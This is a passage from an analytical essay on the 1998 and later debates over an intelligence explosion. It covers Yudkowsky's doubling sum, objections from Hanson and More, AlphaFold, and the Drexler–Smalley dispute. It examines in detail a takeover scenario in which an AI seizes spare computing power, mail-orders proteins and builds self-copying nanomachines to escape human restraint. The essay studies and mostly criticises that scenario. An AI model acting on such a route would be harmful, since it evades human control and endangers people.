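The most explicit argument for speed came from *Staring into the Singularity*. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that computers would one day reach human level, around 2035 in the version Hanson quoted, and would then do the research themselves. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The waits add up to a finite total:

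2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings fits into those four years, so in theory computing power becomes infinite at the end of them. Papworth (2005) reproduced the opening lines in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In those lines, computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years, and the argument consists of these changes of wording. Solomonoff's equations had also reached infinity in a finite time, but they did so by adding more minds, whereas Yudkowsky made the same minds faster.

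The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one takes k times as much work as the one before. The machines work twice as fast each time, so each wait is k/2 times the last, and for any k below 2 the total is

4/(2 − k) years

With k = 1 this gives Yudkowsky's four years, with k = 1.5 eight years, and with k = 1.9 forty. At k = 2 the machines keep doubling their speed every two years, and above 2 each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion therefore happens only if the difficulty of the work grows more slowly than the researchers' speed.

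Hanson gave several reasons to think the work does get harder. People make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and each further year of schooling eventually brings less benefit. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Computers had been making engineers much more capable for decades, yet chips had not begun to improve faster, because designing them had also become harder.

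In one of the messages from Finney and colleagues, he also asked whose effort set the pace of the doublings. If it was the thinking of all humanity, he could not see why computers had not improved for most of history while the population grew, or why doubling times had not shortened to match when the population tripled after 1930. If only computer engineers counted, he doubted that hiring twice as many next year would halve the doubling time.

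This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because doubling the number of engineers adds work in dividing up tasks and keeping one another informed, while doubling the speed of the same team does not. Hanson also lacked figures on how research effort had grown, and asked whether anyone on the list had them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread over the twenty or so doublings in between, that makes k roughly 1.15 and the sum a little under five years. Hanson was right that the work gets harder, but on these figures it had not been getting harder nearly fast enough to stop the series. The figures cannot show how long the trend would last as transistors approach the size of atoms.

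For software the answer is less clear. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a chance of about 60 percent that software progress would keep accelerating for a time after AI took over the research. The estimate depends on how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one. Forethought's middle estimate is 1.2, but its range runs from 0.4, which would mean a marked slowdown, to 3.6, which would mean a rapid explosion.

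### Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson had pointed out that computers had become vastly faster over the century without much increase in the rate of progress. Yudkowsky answered on 8 September that those computers weren't intelligent, so their speed made no difference. He wrote that once computers could think, progress would "obviously" be proportional to their speed, all else being equal. He added in brackets that this required either problem-solving to be the main bottleneck or the tools for manipulating the world to work on the same timescale as the thinking. Most of the dispute about superintelligence and science is over whether that condition holds.

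When Hanson attacked the four-year calculation, Yudkowsky stopped defending it as a forecast. He replied, in the exchange from Finney and colleagues, that he had meant it to introduce the idea of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He said nothing justified continuing the doublings indefinitely or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still considered the calculation pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that it did show that once technology can improve the minds that make technology, past human progress is no longer a guide to how fast progress will be.

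Feedback alone doesn't show that progress would accelerate, since a machine with k = 3 also feeds its gains back into research and still slows down. Damien Sullivan noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for the loop to become explosive.

Yudkowsky's own forecast rested on his confidence in particular people. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year later. He relied on Drexler for the one-hour estimate because he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology, and he would reassure Drexler if Drexler worried about programming such fast computers. He admitted that he knew of nobody who understood all the fields well enough to project the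 whole curve. The combined forecast could fail even if each expert was right about the others' competence, since a delay in any one field would hold up the rest.

### Waiting for results

Max More, the philosopher who had co-founded *Extropy*, raised the objection most relevant to science. He argued that a humanlike artificial mind running very fast would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies and people who think at ordinary speed. More expected the "speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" to hold back physical and organisational change, though he thought purely intellectual advances might be freer. He gave the example of office computers. Businesses had used them for decades, but clear gains in productivity had begun to appear only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work around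 them.

Such delays change the four-year sum considerably. If three months of each doubling go on manufacturing the new chips, and no amount of thought can shorten them, the first doubling still takes 24 months, 21 of thinking and three of manufacture. The next takes 13.5 months and the one after that just over eight. Eventually each doubling takes little more than the three months of manufacture, so computing power never becomes infinite. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer who also commented, argued similarly that a simple resistive term makes any singularity finite, and that such a term is always present. Growth would still be fast, though, because doubling every three months means a sixteenfold increase every year.

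In medicine, the same delay can account for nearly all the time research takes. A trial of a drug against ageing might take two years to design and twenty to run, so infinitely fast designers would have the answer in twenty years instead of twenty-two. A better mind might find a chemical in the blood that predicts how long people will live, which could allow the trial to stop after two years. But somebody would first have to establish that the chemical predicts lifespan in people taking the drug. More's objection is therefore much stronger against hopes for a quick end to ageing than against hopes for quick proofs or programs. Kevin Kelly later made it central to his attack on what he called thinkism.

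More allowed one exception, which was that physical changes might not take long if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. Yudkowsky went further and expected a superintelligence to reach nanotechnology almost at once. In August 1999 he told the list that, given one worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a badly secured laboratory at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, everything would be over before anyone had time to panic.

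More also doubted that human-level machines would quickly become superhuman. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI was more likely to get stuck earlier, before it understood the architecture of its own program. Once it did, he said, it could redesign its old abilities and give itself new ones. This is a good reply to More's doubt, since nobody can edit a brain and run it again a minute later. But it doesn't remove the delay of experiments, because a program that had rewritten itself many times would still have to wait for the result of a trial.

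Finney thought that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. He imagined a "social shear" in which some people raced ahead, others hung back and still others tried to hold everyone together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. If so, scientific questions might be answered quickly, but the answers would change daily life much more slowly.

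### Limits that speed does not remove

Better tools can shorten delays, but Michael Nielsen was interested in limits that no tool could remove, such as the ban on copying unknown quantum states. He wanted to show, contrary to Vinge's view, that people could say something definite about a world with superintelligence. For instance, a signal faster than light could carry a message into the past. Physicists had no evidence that this was possible and good reasons to doubt it, so Nielsen thought a superintelligence would probably be limited to slow communication between the stars.

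Nielsen expected computer science to supply more limits of this kind. He noted that almost none of the field's important questions about which problems a computer can solve efficiently had been answered. One of them, whether P equals NP, is still open, although AI systems settled several related questions in 2026. Nielsen overstated one example, writing that even a quantum computer had been proven unable to solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently. The proof covers ordinary computers, and in 1998 nobody had extended it to quantum ones.

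Limits from computational complexity are also less restrictive than they seem, because they usually rule out a fast method that works on every case, while a scientist may need only the cases that occur in nature. In 1998 mathematicians proved that even a much simplified version of protein folding is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so hardly anyone expects a fast method for all possible chains. But real proteins do fold, many of them in less than a second, and the theorem does not show that a machine could never predict their shapes.

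Vinge conceded most of this. He had once suggested, or perhaps had a character suggest, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He now agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Unlike Yudkowsky, he also did not expect superhuman minds to work out first causes.

### Vinge's answers

Vinge repeated his comparison with evolution and called a very sudden transition a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Finney defended him, suggesting that faster computers had not yet sped up progress because simulation tools were still below the threshold at which they would matter. He thought problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor if machines came to have billions of times humanity's computing power and comparable methods for solving problems. Hanson answered that even if total computing power set the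 pace and kept growing at its current rate, it would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. That would still have been far faster than the world economy, which was then taking between fifteen and twenty-five years to double.

In his most interesting reply, Vinge argued against himself. He asked readers to imagine that it was 2050, nothing had happened, and they had to explain why this had been obvious all along. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce steady progress rather than an explosion. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure what software achieves. But when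 he ranked the possible futures in September 1998, he put a failure to manage complex software second, just behind a very rapid takeoff.

Computer chess looks like a case of Murphy's Counterpoint. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, published a graph of the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the programs grew exponentially. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A lead of 100 rating points gives a player an expected score of 64 percent, or odds of nearly two to one, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A linear rise in ratings therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for scientific discovery, so people who agree about every event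 can still disagree about whether progress is explosive.

Vinge also suggested watching how programmers built large systems in the years ahead. If they went on specifying exactly what those systems did, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Neural networks, which programmers train instead of writing line by line, took over much of AI research from about 2012. Few forecasts from the debate have held up so well, though this one covered only how people would build the machines, not what the machines would find out.

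Hanson had hoped for a defence of a specific claim but did not get one. On 16 September, in another of the messages from Finney and colleagues, he conceded with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had come to think that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but would not elaborate on or defend them. Hanson added that Drexler had also expressed dramatic views in private about the pace of nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never defended them in public.

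### The comparison with religion

Several commentators thought the idea appealed to people for reasons other than its arguments. David Brin, a scientist and novelist, placed it in a long line of hopes for transcendence through knowledge and skill, along with Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics and the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. Max More saw in it the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world and the thousand-year kingdom. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had complained earlier that people ended discussions by declaring that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, much as believers say "It is the Will of God".

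Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later took up the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the main elements of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil, including a radically better world soon to come and new bodies for the people who enter it. Yudkowsky's account of his own conversion also fits the comparison. He recalled reading one sentence on page 47 of Vinge's *True Names*, thinking that Vinge was right, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

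The comparison helps to explain which questions people brought to the subject. Nothing in computer science suggests that a faster researcher would discover why anything exists, but people have long expected an answer from God. The comparison may also explain why so many enthusiasts were content not to say how a superintelligence would cure ageing. Vinge noticed a related danger in Yudkowsky's argument that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. He replied that he found Yudkowsky's comments deeply moving. But he warned that many successful ideologies had combined these two claims whether or not they were true, and added that sometimes they are.

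The attraction of superintelligence is a poor guide to who believed in a sudden Singularity. Max More felt it as strongly as anyone and looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, yet he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". David Brin, who had listed all the earlier false hopes, believed that a singularity was highly likely because he found the alternative too awful to accept. This gave him a reason to hope for one but no evidence that it would happen.

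People's occupations are a better guide to their views. More remarked that computer scientists find it easier than economists do to imagine the world being transformed overnight. Yudkowsky made the same observation in a parody of the King James Bible, which Finney and colleagues include. In it, each man sees the Singularity in terms of his profession. Drexler sees control over matter, Hanson sees another economic revolution, and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, sees intelligence as the source of all power. A programmer can test an idea in seconds and can easily come to regard thinking as the slow part of the work. Someone who had spent years studying aging in mice would probably have had a different impression, but no experimental biologist seems to have taken a prominent part in the debate.

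Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, offered an explanation that didn't rely on religion or professional bias. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. He said forecasters had extrapolated population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. They next extrapolated expansion into space, but switched to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

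### Courts and bets

Members of the same circle had also proposed ways for people to settle scientific disputes in the meantime. In the chapter "Finding the Facts" of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described "fact forums", which he developed from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for a science court. Each side lists its main factual claims in order of importance. A referee works down the lists, using argument, cross-examination and negotiation to look for statements that both sides accept. Where they still disagree, a technically competent panel writes an opinion on what seems to be known and what remains uncertain. The forum gives no policy advice, leaving value questions to politics.

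A forum of this kind would have suited the 1998 debate. Yudkowsky might have had to start his list with a claim such as "making researchers twice as fast halves the time to the next doubling". The referee could then have had everyone look for the figures Hanson wanted, though the forum could not have produced figures that nobody had collected.

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities mostly reward researchers for being popular with other insiders. To reward people for being right, he proposed the markets for betting on scientific claims in which Bostrom later saw promise. For example, a bank takes $10 and hands over two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. The bank runs no risk, because exactly one of them will pay. If people then trade the rain coupon at $3.20, the price implies a 32 percent chance of rain.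 For a scientific claim, a panel of judges would decide which coupon pays, if necessary many years later. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the proposal as *Could gambling save science?* (1995).

In Hanson's most detailed example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle. It spends millions subsidising a betting market instead of choosing a team of physicists. Traders put the chance that the mass is above 0.1 electronvolts at about 5 percent. A laboratory calculates that two researchers could find out in three years for $300,000, and does the experiment in secret. When the experiment ends, the market's figure is 4 percent, but the laboratory's results put the chance at no more than 0.1 percent. The laboratory quietly buys coupons that pay if the mass is low, which brings the market's figure for a high mass down to 2.5 percent. It then publishes,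 spends a few months persuading other physicists, and starts selling its coupons when the figure has fallen to 0.7 percent. It makes $400,000, or $100,000 after expenses.

A coupon that pays $1 if the mass is low would cost the laboratory between 96 and 97.5 cents and sell for about 99.3 cents, a gain of roughly 2.5 cents. To make $400,000, the laboratory would have to buy nearly 16 million coupons for about $15 million, so it would need a rich backer. Experiments that confirm what most people already believe earn very little per dollar staked, while a surprising result could return many times the stake.

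*Prediction Markets for Science* (2015), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, objected that the only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to do an experiment. Few bettors will have done one, so most contribute only opinions. The neutrino story answers this objection, because there the market pays for the experiment, but only if somebody subsidises the market heavily enough. Without a subsidy, a betting market works best on analysis questions, where many people each know part of the relevant evidence and the price combines what they know.

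Researchers eventually tried the idea on whether published experiments would replicate. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) traces the first such market to a conversation in a bar, where Anna Dreber, an economist in Stockholm, was wondering how good her instincts were about a psychology study she considered cute but unlikely to be true. Her friend Thomas Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper, and she and her colleagues set up a market on which psychology findings would fail to replicate. A later market covered 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. The research team had to repeat all 21 experiments to check the traders' predictions, and according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), the traders again did very well at picking the ones that would hold up.

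## From solved protein folding to new machines: the scenario for acting on the world

Max More had conceded that a superintelligence might change the physical world quickly if it had advanced nanotechnology. Over the next ten years, Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute described how an AI with little more than an internet connection might get that technology. The AI would work out how proteins fold, order proteins by email and use them as the first tools of molecular nanotechnology, all in about a week.

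### The parcel of proteins

Kevin Kelly quoted the best-known version in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium in which he argued that intelligence cannot replace experiments. In it, an AI smarter than people takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make small proteins for customers, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. When somebody mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and "can build more advanced nanotechnology".

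Kelly attributed the passage only to "Singularitans". Soon afterwards he quoted the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists among Yudkowsky's writings. The scenario probably comes from that essay or from another of the institute's introductory pages, since Yudkowsky repeated its details, including the sound and the courier, elsewhere.

The ideas in this scenario were older. Drexler had expected engineers to begin with proteins and use them to build harder machines. In 1998 Yudkowsky had mentioned protein folding as a way for an AI to get better hardware, and in 1999 he imagined an AI getting into a laboratory at Zyvex. *Nanotechnology*, a message to the Extropian list in November 1996, dismissed the world of Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, where nanotechnology is a familiar part of life. It predicted that smarter minds would arrive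 first and that human history would end in under thirty years.

Yudkowsky put figures on his fear of a nanotechnological war in 1999. He gave nanotechnology at least a 70 percent chance of wiping out humanity and expected the catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ("Grey goo" is the nickname for tiny machines that copy themselves until they have used up everything else.)

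In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI. He took his figures from Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes a one-kilogram mechanical computer that performs 10²¹ operations a second. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each kilogram would have the computing power of ten thousand brains. *Nanosystems* also describes manufacturing systems that copy themselves in less than an hour. An AI with such machines would no longer have to wait for people to build chips.

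Yudkowsky (2006) gave the fullest version of this scenario in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Some laboratories advertised 72-hour turnaround for custom DNA, so he guessed that an AI able to solve protein folding could get from there to new machines in about a week. For a mind a million times faster than a person's, that week would feel like more than nineteen thousand years. He admitted that he had made the scenario up, and suggested that with so much time to think he would probably find a better way.

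Later versions kept nearly the same steps but served a different purpose. In 1999 a quick route to nanotechnology had been good news, because the AI would reach it before any army did. By the 2010s Yudkowsky was using the route to explain why people could not restrain a hostile superintelligence by controlling its money or machines. The final product in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, was "diamondoid bacteria", tiny diamond-like machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air.

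### What each step takes for granted

| Step | What the AI needs to be true | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Take over spare computing power | One mind can run well on many scattered machines | Mostly programming, which the AI can test at once |
| Predict how proteins fold | Known physics or existing measurements are enough to work out the shapes | Analysis |
| Design proteins for a new job | A protein with the right shape will also behave as intended | Part analysis, part observation |
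| Order the proteins and have them mixed | Companies, couriers and at least one helper cooperate | Not a scientific question |
| Get a working device | The parts fit together and function in a real liquid | Observation |
| Build harder and more capable machines | Molecular nanotechnology is possible, and proteins can lead to it | Disputed |

In the scenario, there is time for only one delivery of proteins, and that delivery works. A careful AI could order many versions of each protein in case some failed, but somebody would then have to run an experiment to find out which ones worked, and the results might well call for a second order. The scenario could still work with several such rounds, but it would take months.

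### Drexler and Smalley

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed to build by mechanosynthesis, in which a mechanical arm positions a reactive molecule precisely so that it bonds only where the designer wants. Chemists usually make a substance by mixing enormous numbers of molecules and letting them collide at random.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that no such machine could work. He first calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to put together twelve grams of carbon, which contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. Assemblers that copied themselves would avoid this problem, so his main objection was to the chemistry.

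When two atoms bond, their neighbours shift as well. Smalley thought an assembler would have to control all of these atoms at once, with a separate arm for each. But the arms are made of atoms too, and there is no room for so many in a space about a billionth of a metre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected the atom to stick to the arm that carried it, so the machine could not let go, and called this the "sticky fingers" problem.

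Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed an arm for every atom. The neighbouring atoms are already held in place by their bonds, so one arm may be enough. To prevent sticking, they said, a designer could choose a tool that grips its cargo less tightly than the workpiece does. They pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by joining small molecules in a set order. Every living thing depends on ribosomes, which work without fingers of Smalley's kind.

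The two men then exchanged letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Smalley now agreed that fingers were irrelevant and that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But *Grey goo is unlikely*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his objection that the job would take "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and Smalley pointed out that they work in water, where living things have never made steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work like a factory, with conveyors and arms moving molecules through a vacuum, and would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry works, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

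Kurzweil retold the exchange from Drexler's side in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In 1999 two physicists at Cornell used the tip of a microscope to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. In 2003 a Japanese team used only mechanical force to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and replace them with others. Both experiments would have failed if sticky fingers were a general law. But moving a single atom or molecule is much simpler than building a gear, and Drexler had no working tool.

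In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing at the request of Congress. It found that scientists could do calculations about such systems but could not reliably predict which reactions the systems would manage, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. The committee recommended experiments, in effect treating molecular manufacturing as a question to settle by observation, whereas Drexler had hoped to settle much of it by calculation.

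Smalley's final position is more compatible with the protein scenario than he probably intended. The scenario begins with something much like a set of enzymes in water, which he agreed could do precise chemistry. His doubts apply to the next stage, in which soft, wet machines build hard, dry ones. Much of the research since then has focused on soft, wet machines. At a meeting recorded in the Foresight Institute's *Designing Molecular Machines Workshop Report* (2022), Drexler spoke alongside researchers who build structures from DNA and design machines that living cells could produce.

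### What AlphaFold solved

Progress on protein folding came much sooner. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and asked teams to predict those shapes from the sequence alone. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average percentage of the protein's building blocks that a prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

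In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, scored a median of 92.4, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. Its typical error along a protein's backbone was just under one ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Scientists had sometimes spent years measuring a single shape, and AlphaFold could predict one in minutes or hours, according to Singularity University's *The Singularity Monthly*. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins at the University of Washington.

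AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from measured examples rather than working them out from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. The archive's managers estimate that measuring a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average, so repeating the laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data would cost roughly $17 billion.

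It also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If one building block tends to shrink when another grows larger over the course of evolution, the two probably touch in the folded protein. This evidence came not from experiments but from DNA that biologists had read, which showed the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection among variants.

Protein structure had therefore become an analysis question by 2020. It was much less clearly one in 1971, when an AI would have had seven structures and would have needed to calculate the rest from physics. But AlphaFold may have had more measurements than it needed. Researchers who rebuilt the program as OpenFold found that they could train it on about 10,000 measured protein chains, less than a tenth of the total, and lose little accuracy, although they still used the evolutionary comparisons.

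Yudkowsky was right that solving protein folding would not take a computer the size of a planet. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do it without one, and that he heard this less after AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had needed only a few weeks on a moderately large set of chips. But a specialised program solved the problem, not the mind far beyond the human level that he had expected.

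AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but gives little information about how it folds. Many proteins also work by switching between shapes, and some parts have no fixed shape at all. When DeepMind ran the program on nearly every human protein, it produced confident predictions for only 58 percent of the amino acids. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. In the 2024 round of CASP, the assessors found that programs had correctly predicted the basic fold of every separate protein unit. Large assemblies and RNA remained much harder to predict.

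### Proteins made to order

An AI in the scenario has to work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold, starting with a job, such as gripping a certain molecule, and finding a sequence that will do it. Biologists had begun to design proteins well before AlphaFold, and some of their results look like the contents of Yudkowsky's parcel. Scientific American's *Artificial Proteins Never Seen in the Natural World* describes how, in 2019, Neil King's group at the University of Washington designed two small proteins that snap together into balls about the size of a virus when mixed. A COVID-19 vaccine built on these particles won approval in South Korea in 2022. Another team led from the same university designed proteins that assemble in neutral liquid and separate in acid, according to R&D World.

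Protein designers have since moved from designing shapes towards designing behaviour. In early 2025 Baker's laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction, so people can now make at least simple versions of what Smalley asked for. The University of Washington (2025) reported work on proteins that would let a drug act only where several chemical signals overlap in the body. *Advances in the design and manipulation of self-assembling peptide and protein nanostructures* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews designs that form cages, layers and more complicated assemblies.

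These successes still depend on testing. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its program Chai-2 had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with no more than 20 designs for each. About 16 percent of the designs stuck to their target, a very high rate for antibodies, and about half of the targets got at least one that did. Suppose that a device needs a dozen different parts, that each is about as hard to design as one of these antibodies, and that the chances are independent. The probability of having a working version of every part after one order is then

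(1/2)¹² = 1/4096

If a better designer raised each part's chance of working to 95 percent, the whole set would work slightly more than half the time, so better thinking would help a lot. But binding to a target is much simpler than building something, and the calculation assumes that parts that work separately also work together.

Small errors can also have large effects. University of Delaware researchers reported in February 2026 that they had designed tiny protein-like particles that assemble into ordered structures in both acids and alkalis. Slight changes to the particles' surface could greatly alter their behavior, and the group expected to spend the next decade exploring this. Making proteins in bulk is a separate difficulty. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes lower manufacturing costs as essential if biology is to supply a large share of the world's materials.

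By the end of 2026, the first half of the scenario had largely come true. Computers predict most protein shapes, companies make proteins to order, and some designed proteins assemble themselves when mixed. Thousands of biologists and a few specialised programs did this work over decades. Nobody has made a protein device that takes instructions and builds other machines. The later steps still look very difficult six years after AlphaFold 2, which counts against the idea that protein folding was the main obstacle. This is not strong evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because no superintelligence has tried.

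### The trouble with diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reviews attempts to build the hard machines directly. titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who simulates materials at the atomic scale, wanted to know how far research had got towards the machines in *AGI Ruin*.

The most serious attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began in the early 2000s. They chose diamond-like materials because these are very strong and stiff. They planned to place atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many assembly tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030.

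Nearly all of the group's work was calculation. In one paper, they simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonds to the surface readily, but when the tool pulls away, tearing the pair off takes less energy than leaving it behind. With germanium atoms at the tip, the tool failed to release the pair in four of five simulated attempts, and with silicon it failed every time. This is very close to the sticky fingers problem Smalley described, and it appeared in his opponents' own simulations. In a later paper, the group reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, though a reader suggested that atomic vibrations might explain the result.

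Only one experimental team joined, under Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Drexler's ideas in a 2004 debate. The team gave up on diamond after ten months because atomic-scale pictures of its surface were so hard to get that only one group seemed to have managed it. Without a picture, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. Moriarty's team turned to silicon and made a tiny switch that a microscope tip could flip. Years of calculation about the best tool had not revealed the imaging problem, which became obvious once somebody tried the experiment.

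titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it was possible at all. AI would help, but accurate simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer, and people still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong with the last attempt. For the short-term forecast, titotal assumed that no intelligence explosion would happen.

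Several readers thought this assumption missed the main point. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one wrote that the essay was about what human researchers could soon achieve, while Yudkowsky was talking about a superintelligence. titotal replied that the physical difficulties were surely relevant to whether any mind could overcome them quickly. Another reader wrote that an AI could wait weeks or even months for a simulation if nobody noticed. That is a fair answer to the claim that the AI would fail, but it is inconsistent with the claim that the AI would finish within days.

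Others said that diamond was only an example, and that a hostile AI could do enough harm with engineered biology. One reader compared this to a passenger who says ten times that the ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer shows that they are sound, answers that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may still be right, the reader argued, but everyone should worry a little less. A second reader objected that the real warning had been about a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were just one thing he might use. Losing one method hardly matters if there are many others, but Yudkowsky had chosen this one because people could analyse it in detail, so its problems should lower confidence in methods that nobody has analysed at all.

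Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the former Singularity Institute, revised the argument in 2025 in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement starts from living things such as algae, which are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. Weak forces hold folded proteins in shape, and Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution produced such flimsy material because it is easy to modify in small steps, whereas an engineer can make larger changes at once. In answer to Smalley's point about materials, they say that proteins help cells make bone and wood, and might similarly help make tools for working with something stronger.

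The examples support the claim that better machines than cells are possible, but they give much less information about how long inventing them would take. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that showing something is physically possible does not prove that an early superintelligence could build it. Their best guess is that it could, because the work seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they do not expect the testing to take very long. They explain in some detail why they think the work is mostly cognitive, but the experience with diamond is mainly relevant to how long the testing would take.

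Their conclusion also no longer depends on nanotechnology. The AI in the book's central takeover story has no general ability to build with individual atoms, and they left the subject to the supplement because they think humanity would lose even without it. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors made a similar choice in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast in which AIs gain physical power by designing robots and directing the factories that build them. These AIs move extraordinarily fast by industrial standards but still take years, compared with a weekend for the AI in Kelly's quotation.

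## How little data would be enough: the falling apple argument of 2008

The AI in the protein scenario can start from everything people have written about chemistry, but in his May 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky considered a mind with almost no data. He claimed that a superintelligence looking through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. Few writers have made a stronger claim about how much reasoning can do with little observation, and this one is precise enough to check with arithmetic.

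### A message in the stars

Most of the essay is a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Scientists treat the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after a month and a half, leaving about four million bits that scientists spend years studying. One leading theory is that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later. More follow, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

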